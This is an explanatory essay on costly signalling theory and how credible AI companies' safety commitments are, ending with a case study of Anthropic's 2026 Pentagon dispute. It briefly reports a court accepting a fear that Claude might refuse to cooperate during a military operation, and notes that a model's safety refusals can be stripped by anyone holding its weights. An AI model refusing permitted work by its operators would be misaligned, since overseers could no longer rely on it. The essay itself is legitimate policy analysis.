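# Costly signalling and the credibility of technology companies' safety commitments

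## What is a costly signal, and why is a promise weak evidence on its own?

Costly signalling is a theory in economics and evolutionary biology about how one party can convince another of something the other cannot observe. It applies when a party knows something about itself that outsiders do not, and gains if they believe its claim, whether or not the claim is true. A technology company that says it puts safety ahead of profit is in that position. Its managers know, at least roughly, how much revenue they would give up to avoid doing harm, but customers, regulators and prospective employees do not. They cannot find out by asking, because a company that would give up nothing has as much reason to say "a great deal" as a company for which that is true. Either company would gain customers and staff by being trusted, and might keep regulators away.

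AI developers have made many such promises in writing. In 2023 the White House secured eight voluntary commitments, signed by 15 leading AI companies. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) groups them under three duties: making sure that products are safe before release, securing models and systems, and earning public trust, which includes reporting publicly on what the models can do. Some developers have also published frontier safety frameworks, policies that state which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic introduced its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in 2023. The most expensive promise a company can make in such a policy is to hold back a model it could otherwise sell.

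Outsiders are badly placed to check any of this. In *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023), the philosopher Rosenstock points out that developers almost always know more than the people trying to interpret their statements, and that the newest knowledge in the field builds up inside companies.

### Cheap talk

Economists call the hidden fact the sender's type. This argument requires only two types, a careful company that will accept real losses for safety and a careless one that will not. Actual companies fall along a range, and people inside the same company have different priorities, but the argument still holds.

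A statement is cheap talk if it costs the speaker the same whether it is true or false. Aumann and Hart's *Long Cheap Talk* (2003) describes it as conversation that is "unmediated, non-binding, and payoff-irrelevant". Such talk can still inform people, depending on what the two sides want. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare describe the two extremes. If speaker and listener want the same outcome, there is an equilibrium (a pattern of behaviour that neither side has a reason to leave) in which the speaker reveals everything. If one side's gain is always the other's loss, talk leaves both exactly as well off as if the speaker had said something meaningless.

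*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a speaker and a listener whose interests only partly align. The speaker knows the exact value of something, such as the size of a risk, and the listener acts on what the speaker says. In equilibrium, the speaker divides the possible values into ranges and reports only which range contains the true value. The report is honest but deliberately imprecise. A company's promise of appropriate safeguards, with no figure by which anyone could judge them, resembles such a report, although vague language has other causes too, such as legal caution.

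A company's promise to put safety first is weak evidence that it is careful, because careful and careless companies both want outsiders to think they are careful. Suppose outsiders trusted any company that made this promise. Careless companies would then make it too, since it costs them nothing. Outsiders would find that the companies that promise are no more careful than companies in general, and the promise would lose any value it had as evidence.

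Few real promises are pure cheap talk, where lying has no consequences for the speaker. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* places cheap talk at one end of a continuum and verifiable disclosure, where a party can keep quiet but cannot lie, at the other. A company that breaks a public promise may face a lawsuit or a staff revolt. Its promise carries some information because of those risks, and would carry almost none without them.

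Knowing that the person who wrote the promise meant it doesn't help much either. Rosenstock points out that the people who draft corporate ethics principles may be honest about their own intentions, but the document can still be useless for predicting what the company will do, because the drafters don't decide which products the company releases.

### Spence's model

Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, asked how employers could learn from what applicants choose to show them. He argued that employers can use a signal to tell applicants apart only if it costs the more productive ones less, and used a small numerical model to show how this works.

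The model assumes that each worker in Group I produces 1 and each worker in Group II produces 2. The employer cannot see which group a worker belongs to, but can see how much education each worker has. An amount *y* of education costs a Group I worker *y* and a Group II worker *y*/2, counting effort as well as money. Education does not make anyone more productive.

Suppose the employer believes that anyone with at least *y*\* of education belongs to Group II, and pays such people 2 and everyone else 1. A worker will get either no education or exactly *y*\*, since any other amount costs more and earns nothing extra. Group I workers choose no education if the wage of 1 is greater than 2 − *y*\*, which requires *y*\* to be above 1. Group II workers choose *y*\* if 2 − *y*\*/2 is greater than 1, which requires *y*\* to be below 2. For any threshold between 1 and 2, only Group II workers get the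 education, so the employer's belief is correct.

A threshold of 1.9 sorts the workers no better than a threshold of 1.1 and only makes Group II pay more for education. Spence also found equilibria in which the employer learns nothing from the signal. In these, the employer holds different beliefs, and everyone gets the education because anyone without it would look like a Group I worker. A qualification can therefore remain a job requirement for years without distinguishing good workers from bad.

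Biologists reached a similar idea by studying animal displays. Zahavi proposed in 1975 that a peacock's train is reliable evidence of the bird's quality because it is a handicap. Grafen's *Biological Signals as Handicaps* (1990) showed mathematically that honest signals can persist if advertising costs lower-quality males more, but not if it costs nothing or costs all males the same.

### The same logic applied to a company

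Suppose a company gains 100 units if outsiders believe it is careful. It can make a visible sacrifice, such as delaying a product for extra testing. A careful company loses 60 units from the delay, and a careless company loses 130. The first row of the table shows the result, and the second row shows what happens if being believed is worth 150 instead of 100.

| What outsiders' belief is worth | Careful company, cost 60 | Careless company, cost 130 | Who makes the sacrifice |
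|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | gains 40 | loses 30 | only the careful company |
| 150 | gains 90 | gains 20 | both |

In the first row, only careful companies send the signal, so anyone who sees it can tell that the sender is careful. This is called separation. The second row shows pooling, where both types send the signal and observers can't use it to tell them apart. The delay is just as long and costs each company just as much in both rows, so an observer who looked only at the size of the sacrifice would draw the same conclusion from both and be wrong in the second.

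A signal separates careful companies from careless ones when being believed is worth more than the signal costs a careful company but less than it costs a careless one. If the careful company's cost in the first row fell from 60 to 5, the signal would work just as well. A much larger sacrifice, costing a careful company 140 and a careless one 145, would show nothing if belief were worth 150, because both would make it. Számadó, Zachar and Penn (2025), in *A general signalling theory*, make this point central to their criticism of the handicap principle in biology. They argue that Grafen misread his own model. In their reading, its signals are honest because deception costs a poor-quality male more than it gains him, and the cost to honest males is neither necessary nor sufficient for honesty. They want biologists to drop the term "costly signalling" altogether. The term is standard in the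 literature on companies and states, but their objection is a good reason to be suspicious whenever a company offers the size of a sacrifice as proof.

The condition for separation is that the value of being believed lies between the two costs. *On the Convergence of First-Order Methods in Signaling Games* (2026) gives the same condition for a two-type version of Spence's game, and notes that pooling can survive even when the condition holds. In the example, pooling would survive if outsiders dismissed every delay as publicity. A delay would then cost a careful company 60 and gain it nothing, so the company would stop delaying, and outsiders would never see a delay that might prove them wrong.

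Pooling can also occur when imitation becomes less costly. *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (2026) studies people who signal through the quality of something they produce. To separate the types, the signal must cost the low type at least as much as that type would gain by passing for the high type. Help from AI can lower the cost of imitation until both types pool. A long safety report is a likely example of such a signal. It used to take many hours of staff time, which a careless company would have been reluctant to spend, but a language model can now draft much of it.

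In the second row of the table, a careless company gains the full 150 only while outsiders take the sacrifice at face value. Once they notice that careless companies make it too, they will trust it less. If the benefit of being believed falls in proportion to their confidence, imitation stops being worthwhile when they are less than about 87% sure that a company making the sacrifice is careful (130 divided by 150). Some careless companies then stop imitating, which makes the signal more informative again. Complete pooling requires outsiders who do not adjust their beliefs, or a reward that depends only on having made the sacrifice, such as a contract open to every company that signed a certain pledge.

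### Why a careless company might pay more

The example depends on the gap between 60 and 130, and in a real case that gap has to be explained. One source is the value each company places on the business it gives up. A careful company would have spent part of the delay on testing anyway and places little value on selling a product that might hurt people, while a careless company counts every lost sale in full.

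Inspections and penalties can also make a commitment more costly for a careless company than for a careful one. A company that agrees to admit inspectors, or to accept a penalty for violations, expects to lose more if it thinks the inspectors will find something. Changing its practices also costs a careless company more, because it has to hire a testing team and teach its product managers to wait for test results, while a company that already has such a team and acts on its findings has little to change.

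A costly signal does not automatically separate careful companies from careless ones. A rich careless company may feel a loss less than a poor careful one, in which case the signal picks out the rich. A more troubling problem is that the careless company may gain more from being trusted. Patell and Guest (2026) raise this problem for states in *Demonstrating Restraint*, which examines how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. They conclude that spending money up front would do little, because an aggressive state has more to gain from a reputation for restraint than a restrained state does, since it can wait and then exploit the trust.

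The argument applies to companies in a weaker form. If nobody monitors a trusted company, trust is worth most to the company that plans to cut corners. If being believed is worth 100 to the careful company and 140 to the careless one, a cost of 130 no longer deters the careless one. How often this happens depends on what trust brings. A few more customers are probably worth about the same to both types, but an exemption from inspection would be worth more to the careless company.

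### How much a signal should change an observer's mind

Most real signals fall somewhere between separation and pooling. Many but not all careful companies send them, and so do a few careless ones. The strength of such a signal as evidence is measured by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability that a careful company sends the signal divided by the probability that a careless one does.

Suppose that 80% of careful companies and 20% of careless ones send a certain signal, which gives a likelihood ratio of 4. Before seeing the signal, an observer thinks there is a 30% chance that a given company is careful (the prior). Out of 100 such companies, 30 are careful and 24 of those send the signal, while 70 are careless and 14 of those send it. Once the observer sees the signal, the chance that the company is careful is therefore 24 out of 38, or about 63% (the posterior). In odds, the observer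 starts at 3 to 7 and multiplies by 4 to get 12 to 7.

A fairly good signal therefore moves this observer from doubtful to mildly favourable, and more than a third of the companies that send it are still careless. An observer who started at 10% would end at only about 31%, so the two could see the same signal, reason correctly, and still disagree. Not sending the signal is also evidence, since 6 of the 62 companies that don't send it are careful, just under 10%.

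The same calculation applies to a bare promise. If 95% of careful companies and 90% of careless ones say that safety comes first, the likelihood ratio is about 1.06, and hearing the promise raises the observer's estimate that a company is careful from 30% to about 31%. With perfect pooling, where every company makes the promise, the ratio would be exactly 1 and the estimate wouldn't change. Under perfect separation, no careless company ever sends the signal, so observing it once is enough to identify a careful company.

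These percentages are invented, and real ones are hard to find, especially the share of careless companies that would do the same thing. People impressed by a sacrifice have usually asked whether a careful company would make it, but less often how many careless ones would. The employer in Spence's model learns from experience by hiring people, finding out what they can do, and revising his beliefs before the next round of hiring. Outsiders watching AI developers have only a handful of companies to learn from, and several years without an accident may reflect luck as easily as care. They do have one advantage over the employer, because companies make promises year after year and leave a record, while Spence confined his model to people who enter the market too rarely to build a reputation for honest signalling.

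### Signals and commitments

A signal gives evidence about what a company wants now, while a commitment concerns what it will do later. Patell and Guest define a commitment as a pledge to take, or not take, some future action, and call it credible if the other side believes the pledge will hold. In game theory, the basis for that belief is that keeping the pledge will be the rational choice when the time comes. A company can therefore reassure others by conveying information about its intentions or by changing what it will later have reason, or be able, to do.

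Even a perfect signal of a company's intentions does not commit it to keeping them. A company that really is careful might make a sacrifice that only careful companies make, and correctly convince everybody. Two years later it may have a new chief executive, or the old one may have decided that a rival will do worse things if the company holds back. Patell and Guest call this the type shift problem. Standard signalling models assume that a company's type, such as whether it is careful, stays fixed, but it changes as the people in charge and their aims change. A promise can therefore fail even if nobody lied. They pair this with a power shift problem, in which the stakes grow until costs that once looked large no longer matter. Turning down a small contract is weak evidence of how a company will treat a product worth a hundred times as much.

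A commitment that a company cannot break constrains a careless company as tightly as a careful one, so outsiders can rely on it without knowing which kind made it.

Writers on AI policy often use "costly signal" both for actions that reveal something about a company and for actions that give it a reason to keep its word. CSET, a research centre on technology and security at Georgetown University, defined costly signals in a 2023 policy brief as statements or actions for which the sender is penalised if it backs down. That covers pledges with a penalty attached, which is one of several kinds of cost a company can take on. In Spence's model, the worker pays for his education whatever happens afterwards, and it doesn't stop him from slacking once he has the job. A pledge with a penalty can reveal something about a company, because a company that expected to break the pledge would be less willing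 to accept the penalty. It also gives the company a reason to keep its word later, provided that the penalty is larger than what it would gain by breaking it.

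## What kinds of cost can a company attach to a safety commitment?

A company can back a safety commitment by spending money it will never get back, or by arranging to lose something later if it breaks its word. The political scientist Fearon's *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997) drew this distinction for governments in a crisis and called the methods sinking costs and tying hands. A government sinks costs when it mobilises troops, because it spends the money whether or not it fights. A leader ties her hands when she makes a public threat, because voters will punish her if she backs down.

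A sunk cost, like the cost of education in Spence's model, is the same whether a company later keeps its promise or breaks it, so it can't give the company a reason to keep the promise. It is evidence that the company cares about safety only if a company that didn't care would have been less willing to incur it.

A tied-hands commitment costs nothing to a company that keeps its word. Suppose two companies promise to run certain tests before releasing a product. The careful one would have run them anyway, while the careless one would gain 40 by skipping them. If the penalty for skipping is 50, the careless company will run the tests too, so the pledge costs it the 40 it could have made. If the penalty is only 20, it will skip the tests and still come out 20 ahead after paying the penalty. The pledge therefore costs a careless company either the penalty or the gain from cheating, whichever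 is smaller, and costs the careful company nothing. Separating the two kinds of company requires such a difference in cost, and with a sunk cost the difference has to come from another source.

In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff, whether they tie their hands or sink costs. They do better on average by tying their hands, even though this carries a greater risk of war. Companies face a milder version of that risk, since a developer that had bound itself to a particular test would be stuck with it if the test turned out to be useless. The AI policy researcher Brundage, in *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, concedes that some organisations may find this loss of flexibility unacceptable.

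Fearon found it puzzling that real governments do sometimes bluff. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, answered that mobilising troops both sinks costs and ties hands, since it costs money now and improves the chance of winning a war. Once his model includes both effects, bluffing becomes possible. Many things that companies do also combine sunk costs with tied hands. A developer that hires a large safety team pays the salaries, and if it later ignores the team's advice, some members may resign and explain why in public.

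### Four mechanisms

Fearon's two methods differ in when the sender pays the cost and in whether the cost depends on what the sender does later. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, noticed that these two features can vary independently, so there should be four combinations. He called the missing two instalment costs, which the sender pays in the future whatever it does, and reducible costs, which it pays now but can recover by keeping its word. *Decoding Intentions*, a 2023 CSET brief by Imbrie, Daniels and Toner, applied all four types to AI.

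The table shows what happens when a company attaches a cost of 50 to a promise in each of the four ways, assuming that the company would gain 40 by breaking the promise and would recover all of a reducible cost by keeping it.

| Mechanism | When the company pays | Cost if it keeps its word | Cost if it breaks its word | Does a gain of 40 tempt it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost | at the outset | 50 | 50 | yes |
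| Instalment cost | later, often in stages | 50 | 50 | yes |
| Tied hands | later | 0 | 50 | no |
| Reducible cost | at the outset | 0 | 50 | no |

CSET's examples of tying hands include public commitments to test and evaluate AI models. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card*, a safety report on one of its models, is a product of such a commitment. OpenAI wrote in it that it was sharing the report in line with its voluntary commitments to the White House. That public statement made it easier for outsiders to notice if a later model came without a report. A careless company will still sign such a pledge if it expects nobody to check, or if it would rather face criticism than do the work.

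CSET lists large investments in facilities for testing AI systems as a sunk cost, since the company pays before it has tested anything. A careless company would also build the facility if being trusted was worth more than the building cost, and could then ignore the test results. The sunk amount may also be smaller than it looks. If the facility is mostly computers that the company can use to train its next product, it has given up very little. CSET also counts licensing and registration requirements as sunk costs, but paying a fee that the law imposes on every company is no evidence that a company is careful, unless careless companies leave the market to avoid it.

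Instalment costs include tools that track how a data centre uses its chips, and continuing verification of AI systems. The brief also counts Anthropic's delay in releasing its Claude model as an instalment cost. A careless company can start such measures while people are watching and stop when they lose interest. Quek separates instalments that the sender cannot escape, such as the upkeep of something that would be more expensive to dismantle, from those it can stop. A company can usually escape a promise to spend a share of its budget on safety every year, so the promise needs a penalty for stopping, which is a tied-hands cost.

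Quek illustrates reducible costs with someone who threatens to move out after a quarrel and has already packed. The packing is wasted if they stay but saves time if they go. CSET's example is investment in more interpretable AI models, whose inner workings are easier to examine. This investment makes inspections cheaper for a company that has promised to inspect its models before release. A careless company has less reason to invest, but only if the investment has no other use. If interpretable models are also easier to repair and sell, the company recovers its money whether or not it inspects them.

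Money held in escrow is a more direct cost, because it doesn't depend on an audience that is willing to punish anyone. Patell and Guest suggest that a state could deposit assets with a third party, forfeit them if it broke its commitment and recover them if it kept it. The deposit has to be larger than the gain from breaking the promise, and they note that states have little experience with such arrangements. Businesses have more experience with them. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, describe franchise contracts in which the parent company keeps control of the land and the local operator pays for the fixtures. An operator who lets standards slip can lose the site and most of what he spent on it. They add that this also lets the parent company cheat the operator, and a safety deposit would raise the same worry about whoever had the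 power to declare it forfeit.

There is some evidence on how people respond to the four mechanisms, but it comes from disputes between imaginary countries. Quek told 1,707 American adults that one country had threatened another with war over a piece of territory. He varied the mechanism behind the threat and set its cost at 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale, then asked how likely the country was to carry out the threat. A high cost made the threat more believable under every mechanism, while a low cost helped only if it was reducible. The experiment measured bystanders' beliefs, which may be wrong. In an earlier study by Quek, people played a signalling game. Senders with more resolve sank costs more often, but receivers who saw this signal were no more likely to give way.

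### Removing the option

All four mechanisms leave a company free to break its word and accept the loss. Patell and Guest also discuss foreclosure guarantees, actions that make a promise extremely difficult or impossible to break later. The United States, for example, might build AI systems that lack the most threatening capabilities, such as carrying out devastating cyberattacks, or that have those capabilities but refuse to use them even when the operator asks.

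A company could try something similar by filtering material on dangerous pathogens out of the data it uses to train a model. Most of the obstacles that Patell and Guest list for states would apply to it as well:

- Developers don't know how to make a model refuse reliably, and anyone with access to its weights (the numbers that training produces) can cheaply undo the refusals. The company always has that access.
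- Outsiders would have to confirm that the model they know about has the promised limits, and also that the company has no other model it is keeping from them.
- A model that is safe in itself may help to build a successor that isn't, or contribute to research that leads to a dangerous invention by another route.

Filtering is also reversible, since the company can train another model on the unfiltered data. It has given up only the use of one model for one purpose, and would have to spend time and money to start again. In practice, much of what a company might call foreclosure makes changing its mind slow and expensive, but still possible.

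Companies are better placed than states to make credible commitments in two respects. A company is subject to courts, so it can sign away a right, such as the right to release a product without someone else's consent, and expect a judge to enforce the contract. The power shift problem is also usually milder for companies, because the gain from skipping a safety test is normally financial, and a penalty can exceed it. This second advantage shrinks if a company believes it is about to build the kind of system that worries Patell and Guest.

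### Reputation as a bond

Many company promises have no deposit or written penalty behind them, so the company risks only its reputation if it breaks them. Klein and Leffler worked out when that risk is enough to make a company keep its promise. They assumed that no court would enforce the promise and that managers cared only about money. Customers in their model can detect very poor quality before they buy, but can't tell whether a product is as good as the seller claims. If a firm cheats one customer, all the others know by the next period and stop buying anything from it that they can't check in advance.

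Even this severe punishment isn't enough in a perfectly competitive market, where the price of a good product only just covers the cost of making it. An honest firm has no future profit to lose, so it would always do better by cheating once. Customers can work this out, so they refuse to pay for more than the minimum quality. A firm will keep its word only if customers pay it a premium above its costs and the one-off gain from cheating is less than the present value of the premiums it would lose.

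To find the present value of a fixed yearly sum that continues forever, divide the sum by the discount rate, which measures how much less the firm values money that arrives a year later. At a discount rate of 10%, a premium of 60 a year is worth 600, so a firm that could gain 500 by cheating will stay honest. At 20%, the same premium is worth 300, so the firm will cheat, even though its customers, products and managers' principles are the same.

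Klein and Leffler compare the premium to protection money that customers pay to the firm. Competition for the premium pushes firms to spend heavily on things that would be worthless to a firm that had lost its customers' trust, such as a well-known name or an expensive sign. This spending serves as a hostage. It also informs customers who don't know the firm's costs, because a firm would not have spent so much on its name unless it was earning a premium it would be sorry to lose. The sunk cost is therefore evidence of what the firm has at stake, even if its managers have no conscience.

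In this model, the bond is worth less to a company whose managers think the next two years will decide everything. If they count only two more years of premium, discounted at 10%, it is worth about 104 instead of 600. Even if they see only a one in five chance each year that the premium will end for good, it is worth 160. Managers who believe early success will bring lasting dominance also expect to gain more from cutting corners. Outsiders who expect the industry to carry on as usual will value the bond at 600 and trust the company too much.

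Klein and Leffler found that no premium is high enough if everyone knows the firm's last period in advance. The firm will cheat in that period, so customers won't pay for quality in it, and the firm then has no reason to stay honest in the period before. The same reasoning applies to each earlier period, so no firm ever supplies high quality. The premium can still work if customers know only that the firm will end some day. They also found that a growing firm needs a smaller premium to stay honest, because it has more future business to protect. With growth of 5% a year, a premium that starts at 60 is worth 1,200 at the same 10% rate. A fast-growing AI company may therefore have an unusually strong or unusually weak reason to protect its reputation, depending on whether its managers expect the growth to continue under rules in which reputation still matters.

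### How a signal fails

A penalty has no effect if nobody can tell whether the company has broken its promise. In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1, a family of models that it said outperformed some of its existing ones on certain tests, particularly in programming. TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025) recounts that the company published no system card, and that a spokesperson explained that the model was "not a frontier model". That judgement may have been reasonable, but OpenAI made it itself. A company that decides what the key word in its policy covers can avoid a breach by deciding that the word doesn't apply. A careless company will prefer wording that leaves it this choice, because it can then sign without risking a penalty.

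Even a precisely worded commitment is weak if outsiders can't detect a breach. In the example above, a bond of 600 deterred a gain of 500 because discovery was certain. If the firm has an even chance of escaping discovery, the expected loss is only 300 and it will cheat. Brundage cites the Volkswagen emissions scandal to show that claims can be hard to verify even about cars, a much narrower technology than AI. Giving outsiders the information they need to check an AI developer's claims may also compromise security, users' privacy or the company's intellectual property. A careful company may therefore be unable to prove that it kept its word, and a careless one can cite the same risks to avoid disclosure.

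A company loses nothing from even an obvious breach unless somebody is able and willing to punish it. Klein and Leffler's customers can take their business elsewhere, but an AI accident might also harm people who have never bought anything from the company and so can't punish it that way. Investors can punish a company but may not want to, since they share the profit from a product released early. Patell and Guest see the same weakness in promises between states, because American voters might not object if their leaders broke a promise to an adversary and the country gained by it. Quek cites a study by Trachtenberg of a dozen crises between great powers, which found little sign that fear of such punishment, known as audience costs, played a crucial role in any of them.

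The cost may also fall on people who didn't make the decision. If a company pays a fine for breaking a safety promise, its shareholders lose money, while the executive who broke it may have collected a bonus for the launch and moved to another firm. For that executive, the penalty of 50 in the table is close to zero. Similarly, a company might announce that it is accepting lower profits for safety, then recover the money by paying its suppliers less. Careless managers could do this as easily as careful ones, so the announcement is no evidence of which kind the company has.

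Finally, a company can send a good signal and weaken it with another. CSET calls sending several signals at once "multivalent signalling" and notes that these signals may support or contradict one another. Its brief found that OpenAI's detailed safety report on GPT-4 did less for the company's reputation for caution than it might have, because the release of ChatGPT four months earlier overshadowed it. Companies have limited control over this because, as Rosenstock explains, outsiders can treat anything a company visibly does as a signal, even if the company did not mean it as one.

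An observer can combine conflicting signals by multiplying their likelihood ratios, if the signals are independent evidence. Suppose a safety report is four times as likely from a careful company, and a hurried release is four times as likely from a careless one. The two cancel out, so an observer who gave the company a 30% chance of being careful still does. But the observer must have seen both signals, and a company can promise caution to regulators and speed to investors, so that each audience may hear only the promise meant for it.

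## What does a company show when it gives up revenue?

A company that turns down business usually announces the revenue it will no longer collect. The net cost, which is normally smaller, is the evidence of its intentions. Revenue is not profit, so a company that refuses a contract that brings in 100 and costs 60 to serve gives up only 40. A company that is short of computing capacity may lose even less, because it can sell the same capacity to somebody else. Refusing may also attract customers, staff and investors, and it may avoid problems that accepting the business might have caused, such as resignations.

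Outsiders see how a refusal turned out, but the company had only forecasts when it decided. Suppose that refusing a contract will certainly cost a company 40 in profit. The refusal also has an even chance of provoking retaliation that costs another 200, and a one in four chance of bringing publicity worth 300. The expected net cost is 40 plus 100 minus 75, or 65. If the publicity comes and the retaliation doesn't, the company ends up 260 ahead and critics will say it acted for the money. If the retaliation comes and the publicity doesn't, the company ends up 240 behind and appears to have sacrificed a lot for its principles. Only the expected cost of 65 is evidence of how much it was willing to give up, because it made the same decision in both cases.

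That figure depends on how likely the company thought the publicity was. If it had put the chance at 50%, it would have expected to gain 10 by refusing, and a careless company would have refused too. An observer therefore needs some idea of what the managers believed at the time.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, use its Claude models for every lawful purpose. Most of the facts are undisputed, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the department awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for this work allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis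 of foreign intelligence, but had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without human control.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions. Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept two, on autonomous killing and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued by email that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that AI enabled forms of surveillance that existing law had not anticipated.

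On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label Congress created for suppliers through whom an adversary might sabotage military systems. He would also bar it from working with the Pentagon, anyone affiliated with the Pentagon, or any other federal agency. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel the company to provide Claude without restrictions. Two days later Amodei said the company "cannot in good conscience" agree. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared that no military contractor could do any business with the company. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March.

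Anthropic therefore knew about the threatened penalty when it gave its final answer. This matters because giving up the contract alone was a small sacrifice. The Indian Express's *Anthropic to fight US govt in court over ‘supply-chain risk’ label* compared the $200 million contract with Anthropic's annual recurring revenue of about $14 billion and valuation of $380 billion. Spread over two years, the contract was worth less than 1% of that annual revenue.

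The penalty could have cost Anthropic far more. The company told the California court that full enforcement would cut its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients by 50 to 100%, and its total 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". In its parallel case in Washington, it presented evidence of possible cancellations worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Litigants have reason to estimate such losses high, especially when they must show serious harm to get an emergency order.

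The losses Anthropic could document were smaller. More than a hundred business customers had contacted it with worries about the designation, and one partner with a multi-million-dollar annual contract had switched to a rival's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. But the court suspended the government's measures on 26 March, after a month, so their effect over a full year is unknown.

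Axios' *Anthropic vs. White House puts $60 billion at risk* (2026) used a larger number, the total that venture investors had put into the company. Adding that money to the lost revenue would count the same loss twice, because investors paid for a share of Anthropic's future earnings.

### The litigation

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the government had relied on two statutes. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for publicly criticising it. The Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit, which was considering the other statute, had refused in April to suspend the designation. It described the harm to Anthropic as a "relatively contained risk". On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one.

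The two rulings rest on different definitions of a supply chain risk. The statute in the California case requires an adversary. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the appeals court held that the other statute does not, and that the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Claude would refuse to cooperate during an operation, whatever its developer intended. The dissenting judge thought this statute also required malice. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, an injunction still blocks the broader designation and the other agencies' measures, but the Pentagon may exclude Anthropic from its own contracts.

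On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear it, because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

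The courts also disagree about what provoked the government, which affects how much of Anthropic's loss came from the refusal itself. The D.C. Circuit's majority concluded that the designation followed from Anthropic's rejection of a contract term and had nothing to do with its public advocacy. If so, refusing the term was enough to bring on the penalty. The California court found that the government had not shown it would have acted as it did over the contract term alone. On that view, Anthropic might have lost little more than the contract if it had refused quietly. The larger loss would then have come from the publicity, which also brought in new customers.

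### Did the refusal pay for itself?

Consumers responded within days. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), citing the research firm Sensor Tower, reported that Claude had overtaken ChatGPT in US phone downloads for the first time. Quartz, using the same firm's data, reported that uninstalls of ChatGPT jumped by 295% in a day when OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon, and that downloads of Claude rose by 51% over the same weekend.

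Some of this growth had begun earlier. Big Technology's *Dario’s Choice and Anthropic’s Future* notes that Claude was number 42 in Apple's App Store before Anthropic advertised during the Super Bowl in early February. The ads took it into the top ten, and it reached first place the day after Hegseth's announcement, according to Reader Supported News' *Anthropic’s Ethical Stand Could Be Paying Off*. The dispute can account for only the last few places, although moving up those places may have brought more downloads than the whole earlier rise.

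Anthropic's revenue also rose steeply. Quartz reported a run rate (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) of more than $30 billion, up from about $9 billion. The aggregator Improve the News put it at $47 billion in *Anthropic Raises $65B, Tops OpenAI at $965B Value*, a summary of a later funding round. In May 2026, the Australian Financial Review opinion article *Anthropic's AI gamble of rejecting the Pentagon has paid off* argued that the company's strategy had doubled its valuation in ten weeks. It compared Anthropic to Uber, which launched illegally in Australia and put up with criminal charges while it built a customer base large enough to force a change in the law.

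The growth doesn't show that the refusal paid off. Quartz attributes it mostly to business customers, reporting that the number spending at least $1 million a year had more than doubled since February, and many of them may simply have wanted a better model. A company that would otherwise have grown from $14 billion to $33 billion could lose $3 billion to a boycott and still reach $30 billion. The injunction had also suspended most of the penalty for much of this period, so Anthropic gained whatever goodwill the refusal earned without bearing the full penalty it had risked. The comparison with Uber assumes that Anthropic refused in order to grow, which is the point in dispute.

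Managers could have foreseen some of the benefit, though. During the negotiations, Fast Company's *Anthropic is fighting with a big client* suggested that the quarrel might help the brand, because it suited the image of a responsible developer that Anthropic was already promoting. Quartz cites card data from about 28 million American consumers showing that new paid subscriptions surged between the first reports of the dispute and Amodei's statement. Anthropic could presumably see that surge in its own accounts before it gave its final answer, even if it couldn't tell how much came from the advertisements. Agreeing also carried a risk. Two days before the deadline, Fortune (2026) reported that outside commentators expected some staff to resign if the company gave in.

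Suppose Anthropic expected the full penalty to cost $3 billion in revenue over a year and gave it an even chance of lasting that long. The expected loss would then have been roughly $1.6 billion, including up to $100 million a year from the contract. Replacing that with individual subscriptions at $20 a month would have taken nearly 7 million new subscribers who each stayed for a year. New business customers could have made up the difference faster, but businesses were also the customers most worried by the designation. If Anthropic's lawyers had given the penalty only a one in ten chance of surviving in court, the expected loss would have been about $400 million, and 1.7 million subscribers would have covered it.

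On these assumptions, Anthropic probably stood to lose more than it would gain when it refused, but this was uncertain enough that a company without principles might have refused too. The assumptions are guesses, and Anthropic's own forecasts would be much better evidence.

### Principle or positioning

People who think Anthropic acted on principle can point out that it had kept both restrictions since it began working with the Pentagon, rather than inventing them for a public fight. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described the private negotiations as respectful throughout and noted that Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Anthropic held to its position after Hegseth named the penalty. It also could not control the size of that penalty, which makes it a more convincing cost than one a company chooses for itself.

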